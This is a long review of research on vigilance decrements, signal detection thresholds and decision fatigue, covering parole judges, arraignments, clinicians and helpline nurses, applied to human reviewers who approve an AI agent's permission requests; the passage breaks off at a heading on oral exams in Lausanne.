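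Joel Warm, Parasuraman and others concluded that sustained watching uses up a limited capacity for processing information. (Their theory resembles ego depletion, but the capacity is not willpower.) According to the resource-control account, capacity stays constant but drifts toward unrelated thoughts, because people lose control over where it goes or choose to use it elsewhere. Both accounts predict that sensitivity will fall, so neither easily explains results in which only the threshold changes.

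Expectations offer a more direct explanation of the threshold. Participants often practise with frequent targets and then face a long watch with very few. At first they expect too many signals and report too many. As they learn the true rate, they report fewer and miss some real signals they would have reported earlier. In 1978 Craig analyzed 30 published studies and found strong support for this pattern. On this account, part of the vigilance decrement is learning and has little to do with tiredness. In the same way, a reviewer who starts out suspicious of a new agent and finds nothing wrong in the first thirty requests would become more willing to approve.

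Learning can't be the only cause of the decline, because Mackworth's participants recovered fully after a half-hour break, and they presumably hadn't forgotten how rare the skips were. Mind-wandering fits the recovery better, but it may not be the only cause either, since jumping spiders show a similar decline. In one experiment, their detection rate fell from about 57% to 40% over three four-minute periods. Klein and Feltmate expect several causes to operate together, in proportions that vary with the task.

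Sharpe, Horne and Blacker (2026), in *Ergonomics Must Take Cognitive Capacity Seriously*, suspect that vigilance has a biological limit that training and motivation cannot remove. They cite a review of occupational studies that found deterioration within 5 to 15 minutes among groups including military personnel, air traffic controllers and lifeguards, and they note that caffeine and modafinil reduce the decline without eliminating it. They concede that the evidence doesn't decisively establish a fixed limit. They worry that a more reliable AI system gives its human monitor more reason to disengage, so the person may be least prepared when the system makes a mistake.

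### Judging numbers and symbols

Cognitive vigilance tasks, in which people judge symbols, are more like reading a command than clock-watching tasks are, but their results are much less consistent. Gyles and colleagues review experiments by Warm's group in which people watched pairs of digits. When the signal was any pair that differed by no more than one, detection fell over time. When the digits also had to add up to between 4 and 14, detection gradually rose. Other researchers tried to reproduce the improvement with complex tasks and failed.

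Some of these experiments may not have measured judgment. In one supposedly cognitive task, people looked for lowercase letters among capitals, and their performance declined more when the letters were crowded by distractors or appeared away from the center of vision, which suggests that people had trouble seeing them. In other tasks, such as deciding whether 7 and 8 differ by one, nobody is really unsure of the answer, so errors are probably slips or guesses, which d′ does not handle well.

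Gyles and colleagues designed their experiment to avoid both problems. They asked people to imagine they were cybersecurity officers watching a network. Every 1.5 seconds, four three-digit numbers appeared, showing the activity on four servers. Normal activity averaged 490 and malicious activity averaged 510, with enough variation that the two overlapped. People pressed a key if the four numbers together looked malicious. In total, 20% of the sets were malicious. The watch lasted 12 minutes, and the analysis covered 180 people.

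There was hardly any decrement. Between the first four minutes and the last four, detection fell by one percentage point, with a 95% interval from a fall of 2.5 points to a rise of 0.6. The false alarm rate fell by 0.8 points. However, in a statistical model of the responses, the lapse rate rose from about 5% of trials at the start to 7% at the end, and people became less likely to guess "malicious" when they lapsed. Their estimates of the averages also became more accurate, perhaps through practice, which partly offset the lapses.

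The threshold also did not shift, which is unusual. Gyles and colleagues think this is because the instructions told participants that normal values were generally below 500 and malicious values above it. People could remember that number and did not have to work out a standard as they went. Reviewers of agent actions seldom have such a definite rule.

The result may also depend on how common the signals were. In a 2019 experiment by Claypoole and colleagues, people compared pairs of digits, and at most 2% of the pairs were signals. Detection fell by roughly 35 percentage points from the first six minutes to the next six. The two experiments differ in other ways too, so rarity may not have caused the difference. If it did, detection in approval queues would be closer to the sharp decline in the 2019 experiment.

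The effect of task complexity is no more predictable. The National Academies Press chapter describes experiments with three displays in which performance began to decline with the first signal, and others with 6 to 36 sources in which the decline was minimal or absent over several hours, although participants in the latter still missed many signals. Practice may explain some of the variation. Fisk and Schneider trained people for several hundred trials until they could do a detection task automatically. Their performance on that task then held steady, while performance on tasks that still needed deliberate effort declined.

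### Rare targets and the best threshold

People miss rare targets more often than common ones, even when they are not tired. This is the prevalence effect, which the psychologist Jeremy Wolfe and his colleagues have studied in visual search, where people look for an object such as a weapon in an image of a bag. Baddeley and Colquhoun found a similar result in a vigilance experiment in 1969. They varied the share of signals from 2% to 36%, and detections and false alarms both rose as signals became more common, which is what happens when people lower their threshold for reporting a signal. In Skinner and Ruacho's 2025 experiment, with targets at 10%, 15% and 20%, people responded more often when targets were more common, but their sensitivity, or ability to tell targets from non-targets, was also higher.

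The prevalence effect applies from the first request, so a reviewer who misses half of the hazards in a long queue might have missed nearly as many in a short one. Some of those misses may even be reasonable. Let p be the share of requests that are harmful. The reviewer's impression of a request has a likelihood ratio: how probable that impression would be if the request were harmful, divided by how probable it would be if the request were harmless. Multiplying this ratio by p/(1−p) gives the odds that the request is harmful. Refusing is worthwhile when those odds, multiplied by the cost of a miss, exceed the cost of a false alarm. Rearranged, the rule is to refuse when

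likelihood ratio > ((1−p)/p) × (cost of a false alarm / cost of a miss)

If 2% of requests are harmful and both errors are equally bad, the cut-off is 0.98/0.02, or 49. The reviewer should refuse only when her impression is at least 49 times as probable for a harmful request as for a harmless one. If a miss is 50 times as bad as a false alarm, the ratio Turan assumed, the cut-off drops to 49/50, or 0.98, and she should refuse whenever her impression is even slightly more probable for a harmful request.

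If the bell curves in signal detection theory have equal width, the best threshold c is ln(cut-off) / d′. The table applies this formula to a reviewer with a d′ of 2.3, the same as Reviewers A and B in the earlier example.

| Harmful requests | Cost of a miss, relative to a false alarm | Cut-off | Best c | Harmful refused | Harmless refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | Equal | 49 | 1.7 | 29% | 0.2% |
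| 2% | 50 times | 0.98 | 0.0 | 88% | 13% |
| 0.2% | 50 times | 10 | 1.0 | 56% | 1.6% |

If a miss is as bad as a false alarm, this reviewer does best by letting about 70% of the harmful requests through. If a miss is 50 times as bad, she should refuse about one harmless request in eight, which would annoy most users of a coding agent. Reviewer A's threshold of about 0.5 would be right if a miss were about 16 times as bad as a false alarm, and Reviewer B's would be right if it were about three times as bad. Both approve too readily if the true ratio is 50.

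In the bottom row, the agent is ten times safer. The best threshold rises and detection falls from 88% to 56%, even though the reviewer is as skilled as before and cares as much about misses. A rising threshold during a sitting is therefore not necessarily a mistake. It is a mistake if she underestimates how often requests are harmful, or if she gives too much weight to the annoyance of a false alarm because she feels it at once, while the damage from a miss may surface much later or fall on somebody else.

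### Breaks, feedback and frequent targets

Mackworth found that a half-hour break after the first half-hour restored performance completely. In 1958 Jenkins found that much shorter pauses can also help. Detection declined much less in people who were interrupted for 30 seconds every five minutes than in people who worked without interruptions.

Urging people to be attentive has a poorer record. Mackworth told one group that an aircraft on a second display would enter a danger zone after an hour, and that they should then expect more signals. Shalev reports that this had no effect. Another group had to listen for a telephone while watching the clock, which lowered their performance overall. After an hour, a phone message encouraged them to try harder, and detection rose sharply. Klein and Feltmate class the call, like the half-hour break, as a salient interruption, and say that merely urging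 people to be attentive did nothing.

Telling people how they were doing also reduced or eliminated the decrement in Mackworth's experiments. A reviewer of agent actions gets little such feedback. She may learn that an action she approved was harmful if something breaks, but if she refuses a request, she may never find out whether it was harmless.

The National Academies Press chapter cites several studies in which people who trained with frequent signals later did better than people who trained with rare ones, whether signals in the test were common or rare. This fits the explanation based on expectations, since people who have recently seen many signals should be readier to report another. That readiness may also increase false alarms, which is worthwhile only if misses do enough harm. If people keep learning the true rate during the watch, the benefit should fade, although these studies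 found that it lasted into the test.

### How an approval queue differs from a watch

In most vigilance tasks, people miss a signal by doing nothing, but a reviewer misses a bad request by pressing "allow". Having to press a button gives some protection against dozing off, but not against a rising threshold, which appeared in the 2026 experiment even though people had to judge every picture. It also creates a risk that someone who has allowed twenty requests in a row will press the button before she has finished reading. The Sustained Attention to Response Task tests for a similar error by having people press a key for every digit except one, such as 3. Klein and Feltmate cite recent work that links errors on this task to a bias toward pressing.

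A permission prompt also stays on the screen until the reviewer answers it, whereas the skip of Mackworth's pointer lasted only a moment. Broadbent concluded in 1971 that detection does not decline over time when signals remain in view. That is encouraging for approvals, but only if the reviewer uses the time rather than dismissing a request after a glance.

Pace matters for the same reason. The experiments that most reliably reduced sensitivity presented an item at least every 2.5 seconds, and participants could not slow the pace. A reviewer who spends thirty seconds on each request, or even four, is working more slowly than that, so her threshold is more likely to rise than her sensitivity is to fall. She can also pause when her attention slips, and trained readers who work through long batches of mammograms do not show the usual decrement. But she could also click through a request every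 two seconds to clear the queue, and Parasuraman found a loss of sensitivity at that pace in a successive task.

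## Parole rulings and other court records

The best-known evidence for decision fatigue comes from records of judges deciding one case after another. In *Extraneous factors in judicial decisions*, Danziger, Levav and Avnaim-Pesso (2011) found that judges on Israeli parole boards ruled in the prisoner's favor about 65% of the time at the start of a session and almost never at the end. After a food break, the rate returned to about 65%. Critics soon offered explanations other than tiredness, and later court records show smaller declines.

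### The parole rulings

Danziger's team collected 1,112 rulings that eight judges made on 50 days over ten months. The judges averaged more than 22 years' experience, and their two boards handled about 40% of the country's parole requests. Most rulings were on parole, and the rest were on requests such as removing a tracking device or moving to another prison. A judge decided about 23 cases a day, spending roughly six minutes on each, with advice from a criminologist and a social worker. The judge chose when to break for a morning snack and for lunch, which divided the day into three sessions.

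The first prisoners after a break still did better even when the researchers controlled for the severity of the crime, months served, previous imprisonments, rehabilitation plans, the prisoner's sex and ethnicity, and each judge's general leniency. All eight judges were more favorable at the start of a session than at the end. Judges who had granted a larger share of requests so far that day were more likely to grant the next one, which is evidence against the idea that they refused everyone once they had filled a daily quota of favorable rulings.

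The fall to nearly zero depends on a few cases late in long sessions. According to the paper's supporting material, the drop is about 45 percentage points when only 80% of the cases in each session are included.

Queue position and time on task had a correlation of 0.72 in these sessions. When a statistical model included both, only position predicted the ruling. Danziger and colleagues took this as a hint that making decisions wore the judges down more than the passage of time did.

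Board members seem not to have noticed the pattern. The researchers showed 16 of them three descriptions of how case order might relate to rulings. Fifteen chose the one in which order made no difference, one thought that prisoners' chances improved during a session, and none chose the one that matched the data.

The paper is more cautious about the cause than its reputation suggests. The researchers speculated that repeated decisions drain judges, who then fall back on the status quo, which for a prisoner means staying in prison. They counted postponements as refusals for this reason, and postponements made up nearly half of the refusals. Refusing did seem to be less work, since favorable rulings took 7.4 minutes on average and unfavorable ones 5.2, and the written verdicts in favorable cases were almost twice as long. But the researchers had not measured the judges' mood or mental resources,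 and they could not tell whether food or rest made the difference. *A Test of the Status Quo Theory of Depletion* (Daljord, Urminsky and Ureta, 2019) quotes a bolder version from the psychologist Daniel Kahneman, who had edited the parole paper for its journal. He wrote in *Thinking, Fast and Slow* that fatigue and hunger probably both played a role.

The Danziger team's analysis leaves out the cases that most resemble routine permission prompts. About five times a day, the prosecution and the defense had already agreed on an outcome and only needed the judge's approval. The team excluded these cases because they were not real decisions between two sides. The judges approved all of them, so the cases also couldn't show whether the judges' scrutiny changed over a session.

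### Lawyers and prisons

If weaker cases tended to come later, the favorable rate would fall without any change in the judges. Danziger's team argued that this was unlikely because the order depended on when each prisoner's attorney arrived. The attorneys could not see the hearings from the room where they waited, so they did not know when the judge had taken a break. This argument does not cover prisoners who had no attorney.

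Weinshall-Margel and Shapard made that objection in a 2011 reply. They interviewed people involved in the hearings, including a judge, and concluded that the order of cases was not random. The boards tried to finish all the cases from one prison before taking a break, and prisoners without lawyers usually came last in each prison's group. They succeeded 15% of the time, compared with 35% for prisoners with lawyers.

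Danziger's team then added legal representation to its analysis and found that the decline remained. Glöckner (2016), in *The irrational hungry judge effect revisited*, points out that the team did not report whether the decline was as steep as before.

Lawyers alone can't explain the 45-point drop. Even if every prisoner at the start of a session had a lawyer and no prisoner at the end did, the success rate would fall only 20 points, from 35% to 15%. But prisoners who come last may also differ in ways the case files don't record, and Glöckner notes that controlling for a rough category, such as the severity of an offense, may not remove all of its influence.

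### A judge who watches the clock

Glöckner's own objection holds even if cases arrive in random order and the judge makes no mistakes. Favorable rulings take longer, so a judge who avoids starting long cases just before lunch, in order to stop on time, also tends to put off the cases that will end in release.

Suppose a third of prisoners deserve release and the judge always rules correctly. A release takes eight minutes, a refusal takes five, and she limits each session to 20 minutes. If she expects the next case to run past the limit, she takes her break early and hears that case first when she returns.

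Any two cases fit into the session. If both were refusals, ten minutes remain, so the third case can be of either kind. If one was a release, seven minutes remain and only a refusal fits. If both were releases, nothing else fits. She reaches a fourth case only after three refusals, and then she has just five minutes left, which is enough only for another refusal. Meanwhile, the cases she puts off are disproportionately releases, and they open the next session. From the second session onward, her rulings look like this:

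| Position in the session | Sessions that reach it | Rulings that are favorable |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 50% |
| 2 | 100% | 33% |
| 3 | 67% | 17% |
| 4 | 15% | 0% |

The favorable rate falls from 50% to zero and recovers after each break, although position has no effect on how she judges any case.

Glöckner simulated a judge like this with more varied ruling times and got a curve similar to the one in the parole study. With five minutes left, the simulated judge had time for 46% of the unfavorable cases but only 12% of the favorable ones.

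Those percentages probably exaggerate the effect. They match bell curves with a standard deviation of about two minutes, but Danziger's team reported about five minutes for both kinds of ruling. With that wider spread, roughly 48% of unfavorable cases and 32% of favorable ones would fit into the last five minutes. The favorable share among cases short enough to start would then be about 27%, compared with 13% under Glöckner's figures and 36% among all cases. This correction is rough because real ruling times don't follow a bell curve, but it suggests that scheduling explains only part of the drop.

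The explanation also requires the judge to know something about the next case. Danziger's team had said that judges learned the details only when the prisoner appeared. Glöckner replies that a rough guess is enough, and that the judge could base it on the amount of paperwork or the presence of a lawyer. When he simulated a judge with no foresight, who stopped once she had passed her time limit, the decline disappeared. A drop of about 15% returned when he made neighboring rulings slightly alike and removed the last 5% of cases in each session, as Danziger's team had done for its graph. The case that runs past the limit is more often a long, favorable one, so removing it makes the end of the session look harsher.

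His argument also weakens the evidence that position matters more than time. If a judge has reached her tenth case after only 50 minutes, her earlier cases were short, and so probably refusals. Since rulings in the parole data tend to resemble those before them, the tenth is more likely to be a refusal too. This shows that judges unaffected by order could have produced a similar graph, but, as the psychology blog Mind Hacks points out, it doesn't prove that these judges were unaffected.

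### Does depletion fit the data?

The psychologist Daniël Lakens argues in *Impossibly Hungry Judges* (Nautilus, 2017) that the effect is too large to have a psychological cause. Glöckner calculated that a fall from 65% to 5% corresponds to d = 1.96, which Lakens compares to the roughly 13-centimeter difference in height between 21-year-old men and women in the Netherlands. If hunger affected people's minds this strongly, he writes, society would fall into minor chaos every day at 11:45, and nobody would have needed a study to discover it. He thinks psychologists should stop citing the finding.

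This is a good argument against depletion as the only cause, but a weaker reason to dismiss the whole pattern, because the figure of 1.96 comes from the most extreme positions. A drop from 65% to 20% corresponds to a d of about 1.1, which is still far more than experiments on depletion would predict. Dang and colleagues found a d of about 0.33 after 30 to 40 minutes of hard mental work, and an effect of that size would lower a 65% release rate to about 50%. Fatigue could therefore account for a noticeable part of the decline, and case order and scheduling for much of the rest.

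Daljord and colleagues tested the depletion explanation differently. If changing the status quo takes more mental effort than keeping it, a judge who has just granted several paroles should be more drained than one who has denied several, and so less likely to grant the next. They reanalyzed the original data and found that it strongly contradicted this prediction if all the judges tired in the same way. When they let the process differ between judges, the data clearly contradicted the prediction for only some of them. They concluded that the status quo theory has little support overall, but that a broader kind of fatigue might still explain the decline.

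Their test assumes that cases came in random order. If the boards grouped cases by prison, as Weinshall-Margel and Shapard reported, prisoners heard one after another may have been similar. Favorable rulings would then cluster even if each one did tire the judge. (Asylum judges tend slightly toward the opposite of their previous decision.) Evidence that the order was not random would therefore weaken both the original study and this argument against its explanation.

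### New rulings from the same parole system

Two of the original researchers, Levav and Avnaim-Pesso, later helped collect more data. In *Early Release via Parole and Recidivism*, Meier, Levav and colleagues (2025) analyzed 804 rulings on new parole requests from 2005, 2006 and 2008, made by nine judges in the same setting. The share of prisoners granted parole fell from about 60% early in a session to about 30% late in it. This decline, with a d of about 0.7, is roughly half the size of the original. With controls, each further position in the session lowered the chance of parole by 1.4 percentage points. The researchers suggest that the decline may be smaller because they did not remove the last 5% of cases this time.

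The new data support part of the objection about lawyers. Of the 12 characteristics the team checked, only legal representation varied clearly with position. Prisoners who came later were less likely to have a lawyer, and prisoners with a lawyer were 18 percentage points more likely to get parole after controls. But the decline remained when the team weighted the cases so that early and late prisoners were equally likely to have a lawyer.

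Meier and colleagues also tested Glöckner's explanation. If judges had been saving long cases for after the break, cases early in a session should have taken longer than late ones, but the team found no clear difference. The decline remained when they excluded the last case or last five minutes of each session, and when they controlled for the length of the previous case. It was smaller, but still substantial, when they excluded the first three cases or the last three. Scheduling is therefore unlikely to explain most of the decline in the new data, though these results can't show how much it contributed to the steeper decline in the old data.

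Judges also postponed more decisions later in a session. The main analysis excludes postponements, so this increase was in addition to the fall in parole approvals. A tired reviewer of agent actions might similarly skip a difficult request and leave it in the queue.

### Arraignments and traffic cases

The largest of these studies, by Shroff and Vamvourellis, examined 96,318 arraignments before 41 judges in a big American city between 2010 and 2015. As noted earlier, it used breaks to test for depletion. An arraignment is a defendant's first court appearance after arrest, at which the judge either releases the person unconditionally or imposes a restriction, usually bail. Few defendants could pay bail on the spot, so most of those given bail went to jail.

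The raw release rate fell by almost 20 percentage points between 9 and 11 in the morning. This drop alone is not strong evidence of fatigue, because the share of felonies, the type of lawyer and the share of cases from each of the two courtrooms also varied with the time of day. After adjusting for these and other differences, Shroff and Vamvourellis found that the rate fell by about six points between 10 a.m. and 1 p.m., and by about six points between 6 p.m. and 9:15 p.m. The rate stayed level in the sessions after lunch and after dinner.

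A six-point decline from around 60% corresponds to a d of less than 0.15. The decline also did not reverse when the judges rested. The release rate was 0.5 points higher in the half-hour after lunch than in the half-hour before it, with a 95% interval from 2 points lower to 3 points higher. There was no clear change after the dinner break either, but some judges seem to have worked through it. These results are hard to reconcile with the idea that a meal restores a drained judge.

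Shroff and Vamvourellis also checked how often judges agreed to the prosecutor's request. This measure is closer to approving an agent's request than a release rate is, because the judge accepts or rejects an action that someone else proposed. In 39,157 cases, the rate of agreement did not clearly change during a session or after lunch. Judges set bail in only 57% of the cases in which prosecutors requested it, so they were not simply approving everything.

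The study is limited as evidence about queues because it measures the time of day, not the number of decisions a judge has already made, though arraignments came at a fairly steady rate for most of the day. Unrecorded differences between cases could also hide a real effect of fatigue, for example if defendants who made a better impression happened to come later. The researchers doubt that such differences would cancel out fatigue almost exactly in several sessions.

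The study found that release rates varied much more between judges than by hour of the hearing. For cases with identical recorded characteristics, the judges' release rates had a standard deviation of almost ten percentage points.

The results from smaller courts are mixed. Hemrajani and Hobert (2024), in *The Effects of Decision Fatigue on Judicial Behavior*, examined all the traffic cases heard in Pulaski County, Arkansas, in 2019 and 2020. Judges were less likely to dismiss charges at the end of a court session than at the beginning during arraignments, but not during trials. Perhaps the evidence and arguments in a trial hold a judge's attention better than a brief hearing does, or courts may handle easy dismissals first at arraignments. Torres and Williams (2022), in *Tired Judges*, studied 284 bail hearings in New Jersey and found that case order and session length affected the bail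 amounts both judges set but reduced only one judge's engagement.

### Were the late rulings worse?

A release rate does not measure how many rulings were correct. Suppose half of the parole candidates at every point in a session deserve release. A judge who releases 65% of them early in the session must be wrong in at least 15 cases out of 100, and one who releases 20% late in the session must be wrong in at least 30. But if only 20% deserve release, the late rulings could all be correct, while at least 45 out of 100 early ones are wrong. If the cases were comparable, the decline in the release rate shows that the judges were inconsistent, but not when they judged best.

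In signal detection terms, the judges' threshold for release may have risen while their ability to tell good candidates from bad ones stayed the same. Distinguishing this from a decline in that ability requires knowing which prisoners should have been released, and court records don't contain that information.

The closest substitute for a direct measure of decision quality is whether prisoners later returned to prison, which Meier and colleagues tracked up to 2013. The chance of return rose by about one percentage point with each later position in the session. If position was effectively random, this means that parole made people less likely to reoffend, so the extra refusals late in a session did harm.

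The same pattern would also appear if prisoners with worse prospects tended to come later. The estimate is also suspiciously large. It implies that parole lowered the chance of return by 64 percentage points among prisoners whose release depended on their position, although only 42% of all prisoners in the data returned. The 95% interval runs from about 13 points to more than 100, so the true effect could be far smaller. However, the team calculates that unrecorded differences between prisoners would have to matter more than three times as much as recorded ones to explain away the link between position and parole.

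Even at face value, the parole studies do not predict that a tired reviewer would approve dangerous actions. For the judges, refusal was both the quicker answer and the status quo. With permission prompts, refusal is still the status quo, but approval is usually quicker. A reviewer who drifted toward the status quo would refuse or postpone more requests, which would delay harmless work but let fewer harmful actions through.

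## Field records from clinics, examinations and lending

Nurses, doctors, examiners and loan officers also decide similar cases one after another, and researchers have searched their records for signs of decision fatigue. Several well-known studies report a drift toward easy or cautious answers as the hours pass. The drift almost disappeared in two recent studies where chance largely determined who judged which case and when.

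### Reports of a decline

Doctors often see patients with coughs and colds that antibiotics won't cure, but prescribing them anyway can be easier because it satisfies the patient and keeps the visit short. In 2014 Jeffrey Linder and colleagues compared prescribing in the first, second, third and fourth hours of a clinic session. They used 21,867 visits to 204 clinicians over 16 months, according to The Hospitalist's *Ego depletion in the clinic*. Prescribing rose during both the morning and afternoon sessions. Linder told Health Data Management, in *Data Shows Docs Prescribe More Antibiotics Late in Day*, that about 5% more patients received antibiotics at the end of a session than at the beginning. Becker's Hospital Review's *Physicians more likely to make mistakes in the afternoon* reports that doctors were 26% more likely to prescribe in the fourth hour than in the first. The two figures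 agree if the 26% refers to odds, because that increase would raise a starting rate of 42% to about 48%.

*Decision fatigue among military primary care physicians* (Gutman, Eskenazi Anoshi and colleagues, 2026) did not find the same rise in two million visits to Israeli military clinics. Doctors prescribed antibiotics to 9.7% of patients with respiratory infections at 8 a.m. and to 8.8% at 4 p.m. X-ray referrals for back pain showed no trend either. The team had chosen to study these two decisions because earlier research suggested that fatigue affects such decisions.

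Other decisions in the same clinics did change during the day. Doctors granted sick leave in 12.4% of visits at 8 a.m. and 8.0% at 4 p.m. Emergency referrals rose from 2.3% to 3.0% during the morning, fell to 2.4% after lunch and returned to 3.0% by late afternoon. Gutman and colleagues attribute these changes to decision fatigue, and the dip after lunch fits that explanation. But soldiers did not arrive in random order, and one who wakes up ill is likely to go to the clinic early. With two million visits, even small differences in who comes at each hour will be statistically significant.

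Breaks are a better test than time of day because they fall at many different hours. Allan, Johnston and colleagues (2019), in *Clinical decisions and time since rest break*, studied about 4,000 calls to 150 nurses on Scotland's national medical helpline. The cautious decision was to arrange for the caller to see another health professional the same day. The odds of that decision rose by 5.5% (95% interval 2.2% to 8.8%) with each call a nurse took after a break, and by 49% on average from just after one break to just before the next. A 49% rise in the odds would take a same-day referral rate of 50% to about 60%.

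The 49% corresponds to a short queue of seven or eight calls over about two hours. The number of calls and the time elapsed since the start of the shift made no clear difference, so queue position since the last break mattered, not the day's total. This is the most direct evidence in the clinical literature that decisions change along a queue, but it is observational. If the nurses could choose when to take breaks and tended to take them after a worrying call, referrals would be more common just before breaks even if no nurse was tired.

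Voting provides a similar test over minutes instead of hours. The same statewide contest appears further down the ballot in places that have more local issues to decide. Augenblick and Nicholson (2016), in *Ballot Position, Choice Fatigue, and Voter Behaviour*, used this variation to compare votes on the same contest at different positions. Voters who had faced more decisions beforehand were more likely to abstain, vote for the status quo or pick the first candidate listed. The researchers estimate that without this fatigue, abstentions would fall by 8%, and that 6% of the propositions in their data would have passed instead of failing.

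This design removes the biggest problem with the clinic records because the contest stays the same, although places with long ballots may still differ from places with short ones. As in the parole rulings, a drift toward the status quo meant saying no more often.

### What the 45% in the medical review counts

Maier, Powell and colleagues (2025) screened 14,740 records for *Systematic review of the effects of decision fatigue in healthcare professionals* and kept 82 studies, 72 of them quantitative. They report significant decision fatigue effects in 45% of the cases that tested the hypothesis quantitatively.

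The 45% is a share of cases, not of the 82 studies, which include eight expert discussions and a review. A case is presumably one analysis of one kind of decision, so a study that examined several kinds could count several times. The figure does not measure how many clinicians get tired or how many late decisions are worse. It also does not measure the size of any effect, because the review combined its findings in words and did not pool them into an average.

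If decision fatigue did not exist and every test were sound, only about 5% of tests would be significant. Fatigue is one possible explanation for a rate of 45%, but there are others. Patients who come late in the day may differ from those who come early, as they probably did in the military clinics. Researchers can also choose how to measure fatigue (by hour, by number of cases or by time since a break) and which decisions to examine. Someone who runs five independent tests of an effect that doesn't exist has a 23% chance of at least one significant result, and publication bias then favors that result over the others. On the other hand, some of the nonsignificant tests may have been too small to detect a real effect.

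Maier and colleagues add that the studies defined decision fatigue inconsistently and measured it inadequately. Andersson and colleagues make the same criticism more sharply. In the studies they survey, researchers counted more antibiotic prescriptions, fewer operations and more urgent referrals all as signs of fatigue.

### Tired and fresh nurses on the same calls

Andersson's team designed its study to remove this freedom. It was a registered report, meaning the journal reviewed and accepted the plan before the researchers had access to the new data. Two team members, Emil Persson and Gustav Tinghög, had earlier published evidence for decision fatigue. They found that surgeons at an orthopedic clinic scheduled operations for about 40% of the first patients in a half-day shift but only about 20% of the last. The plan's reviewers included Julia Allan and Mona Maier, who led the Scottish study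 and the medical review. According to Communications Psychology's *Peer Review File*, they objected to an early hypothesis that tired nurses would use both ends of the urgency scale more often, and the team replaced it.

The data came from 1177, Sweden's telephone service for medical advice, and covered 231,076 calls and 174 nurses. After each call, the nurse rates how urgently the patient needs to be seen in person, on a five-level scale from "wait" to "immediately". A typical shift of six to eight hours includes 21 calls, with a median length of 6.6 minutes.

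The main comparison uses the hours between 1 p.m. and 5 p.m., when the morning and afternoon shifts overlap. The phone system assigns calls to nurses on both shifts effectively at random. During the overlap, the morning nurses had worked for 6.5 hours and handled 25.6 calls on average, while the afternoon nurses had worked for 0.6 hours and handled 4.2. Most nurses work both kinds of shift, so the two groups are made up of similar people. Fatigue would therefore be the obvious explanation for any difference in how they judged callers.

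The second comparison is between busy runs of calls before and after a break. To be included, a nurse had to take at least five calls before the break and five after it, with no more than five minutes between calls. Allan and Maier suggested counting only gaps of 8 to 40 minutes as breaks, and the team adopted that range.

The researchers tested two predictions in each comparison. The first, drawn from rational inattention, was that tired nurses would more often give their personal default, the rating each nurse most often gives for that type of complaint. The second was that tired nurses would give higher urgency ratings on average, because sending a patient to be seen is safer than finding out whether it is necessary.

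| Comparison | Prediction | Estimated effect of fatigue | 95% interval | Support for no effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| End of shift against start | More default ratings | Odds ratio 1.07 | 0.94 to 1.20 | 67 to 1 |
| End of shift against start | Higher urgency | d = 0.05 | −0.002 to 0.10 | 22 to 1 |
| Before a break against after | More default ratings | Odds ratio 0.91 | 0.77 to 1.06 | 26 to 1 |
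| Before a break against after | Higher urgency | d = −0.04 | −0.10 to 0.02 | 48 to 1 |

An odds ratio of 1 would mean no difference. For urgency, the largest estimate in the predicted direction was 0.05, which equals 0.07 points on the five-level scale. This is equivalent to tired nurses raising the urgency of one call in fourteen by one level. Before breaks, both estimates were opposite to the predicted direction.

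The last column gives Bayes factors, which express how many times more probable the data are under one hypothesis than under another. All four favor no effect by at least 22 to 1. However, these numbers depend on the effect sizes assumed under the fatigue hypothesis. The team assumed a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10, although the urgency scale spans only four points. Much of that curve covers impossibly large effects, so the fatigue hypothesis will fit the data poorly if the true effect is small.

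The result for urgency at the end of the shift changes if the assumed bell curve is narrower. The team had planned the study to detect an effect of d = 0.20, half the size of the one in the surgeons' data. With a bell curve of that width, the Bayes factor goes from 22 to 1 against fatigue to roughly 1.4 to 1 in its favor, which is no real evidence either way. For both break comparisons, the evidence stays above 10 to 1 against the predicted effect. The intervals are a better guide than the Bayes factors because they don't depend much on this assumption. They allow for a very small rise in urgency late in a shift but exclude an effect of 0.20.

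Call length and the use of outside advice showed no clearer sign of fatigue. Calls were slightly longer just before a break than just after it, but slightly shorter at the end of a shift than at the start (d = 0.05 in both cases). Nurses consulted colleagues or medical experts about equally often whether tired or fresh.

### How the same records could have shown fatigue

If the researchers had only sorted the calls by time of day, they could have reported a striking decline in decision quality. Nurses gave the highest urgency rating to 14.8% of calls around 8 a.m., 19.3% around 6 p.m. and 21.1% around midnight. The odds of that rating rose by 54% from morning to midnight, slightly more than the rise between breaks in the Scottish study. The highest rating also seemed to become more common with each successive call during afternoon and night shifts.

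Andersson and colleagues think a change in the callers is the more likely reason for the difference. Ordinary clinics close in the evening, and different medical problems come up at different hours. When tired and fresh nurses took calls from the same pool at the same time, most of the difference disappeared. This shows that a large and plausible trend can appear in the records of people whose judgment has barely changed, though it doesn't show that earlier time-of-day studies were wrong.

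Differences between the nurses were much larger than any effect of fatigue. Among nurses with more than 200 calls, one at the lower quartile gave the highest rating to 11.5% of calls and one at the upper quartile to 19.5%. Some of that gap is due to differences in which nurses work nights.

### What the Swedish result leaves open

The end-of-shift comparison provides little evidence about queue position, because the morning nurses had taken lunch and one or two shorter breaks by the time the shifts overlapped. Their 25.6 calls were a total for the day, not for one sitting. Like the Swedish study, the Scottish study by Allan and colleagues found no clear effect of the total number of calls since the start of the shift.

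The Scottish and Swedish results disagree about breaks. If a Swedish nurse takes eight calls in a row before a break, the last five come, on average, three positions later in the run than the first five after the break. If the odds of a cautious decision rise by 5.5% per call, as in the Scottish data, they should be about 17% higher before the break than after it, a d of about 0.09. The upper limit of the Swedish interval for urgency is 0.02. The comparison is rough, because a same-day referral differs from an average urgency rating, but the conflict seems real. The Swedish test deserves more weight because the team fixed its rules in advance.

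The nurse study also has weaknesses. The researchers inferred breaks from gaps in the call log, so some "breaks" may have been paperwork, which would reduce any difference between calls before and after them. They did not measure how tired the nurses felt. They also had no data on how the nurses used their decision support system, which prompted them according to the caller's symptoms. Such a system could keep a tired nurse's questions and ratings consistent, whereas a reviewer who sees only a shell command and two buttons has no similar help.

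The study's most important limit is that it measured shifts in judgment, not errors. A tired nurse who rated one caller in ten too high and another one in ten too low would have the same average as a fresh nurse who rated everyone correctly. In signal detection theory, average urgency works like a response threshold. The results make a large threshold shift unlikely, but a nurse's sensitivity could decline without changing either main outcome in the predicted direction.

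Researchers can test the accuracy of financial forecasts by comparing them with what later happened. Andersson and colleagues cite research in which forecasts became less accurate over the workday and analysts relied more on shortcuts such as round numbers. They consider most of this literature weak, for the same reasons as the medical studies.

### Oral exams in Lausanne

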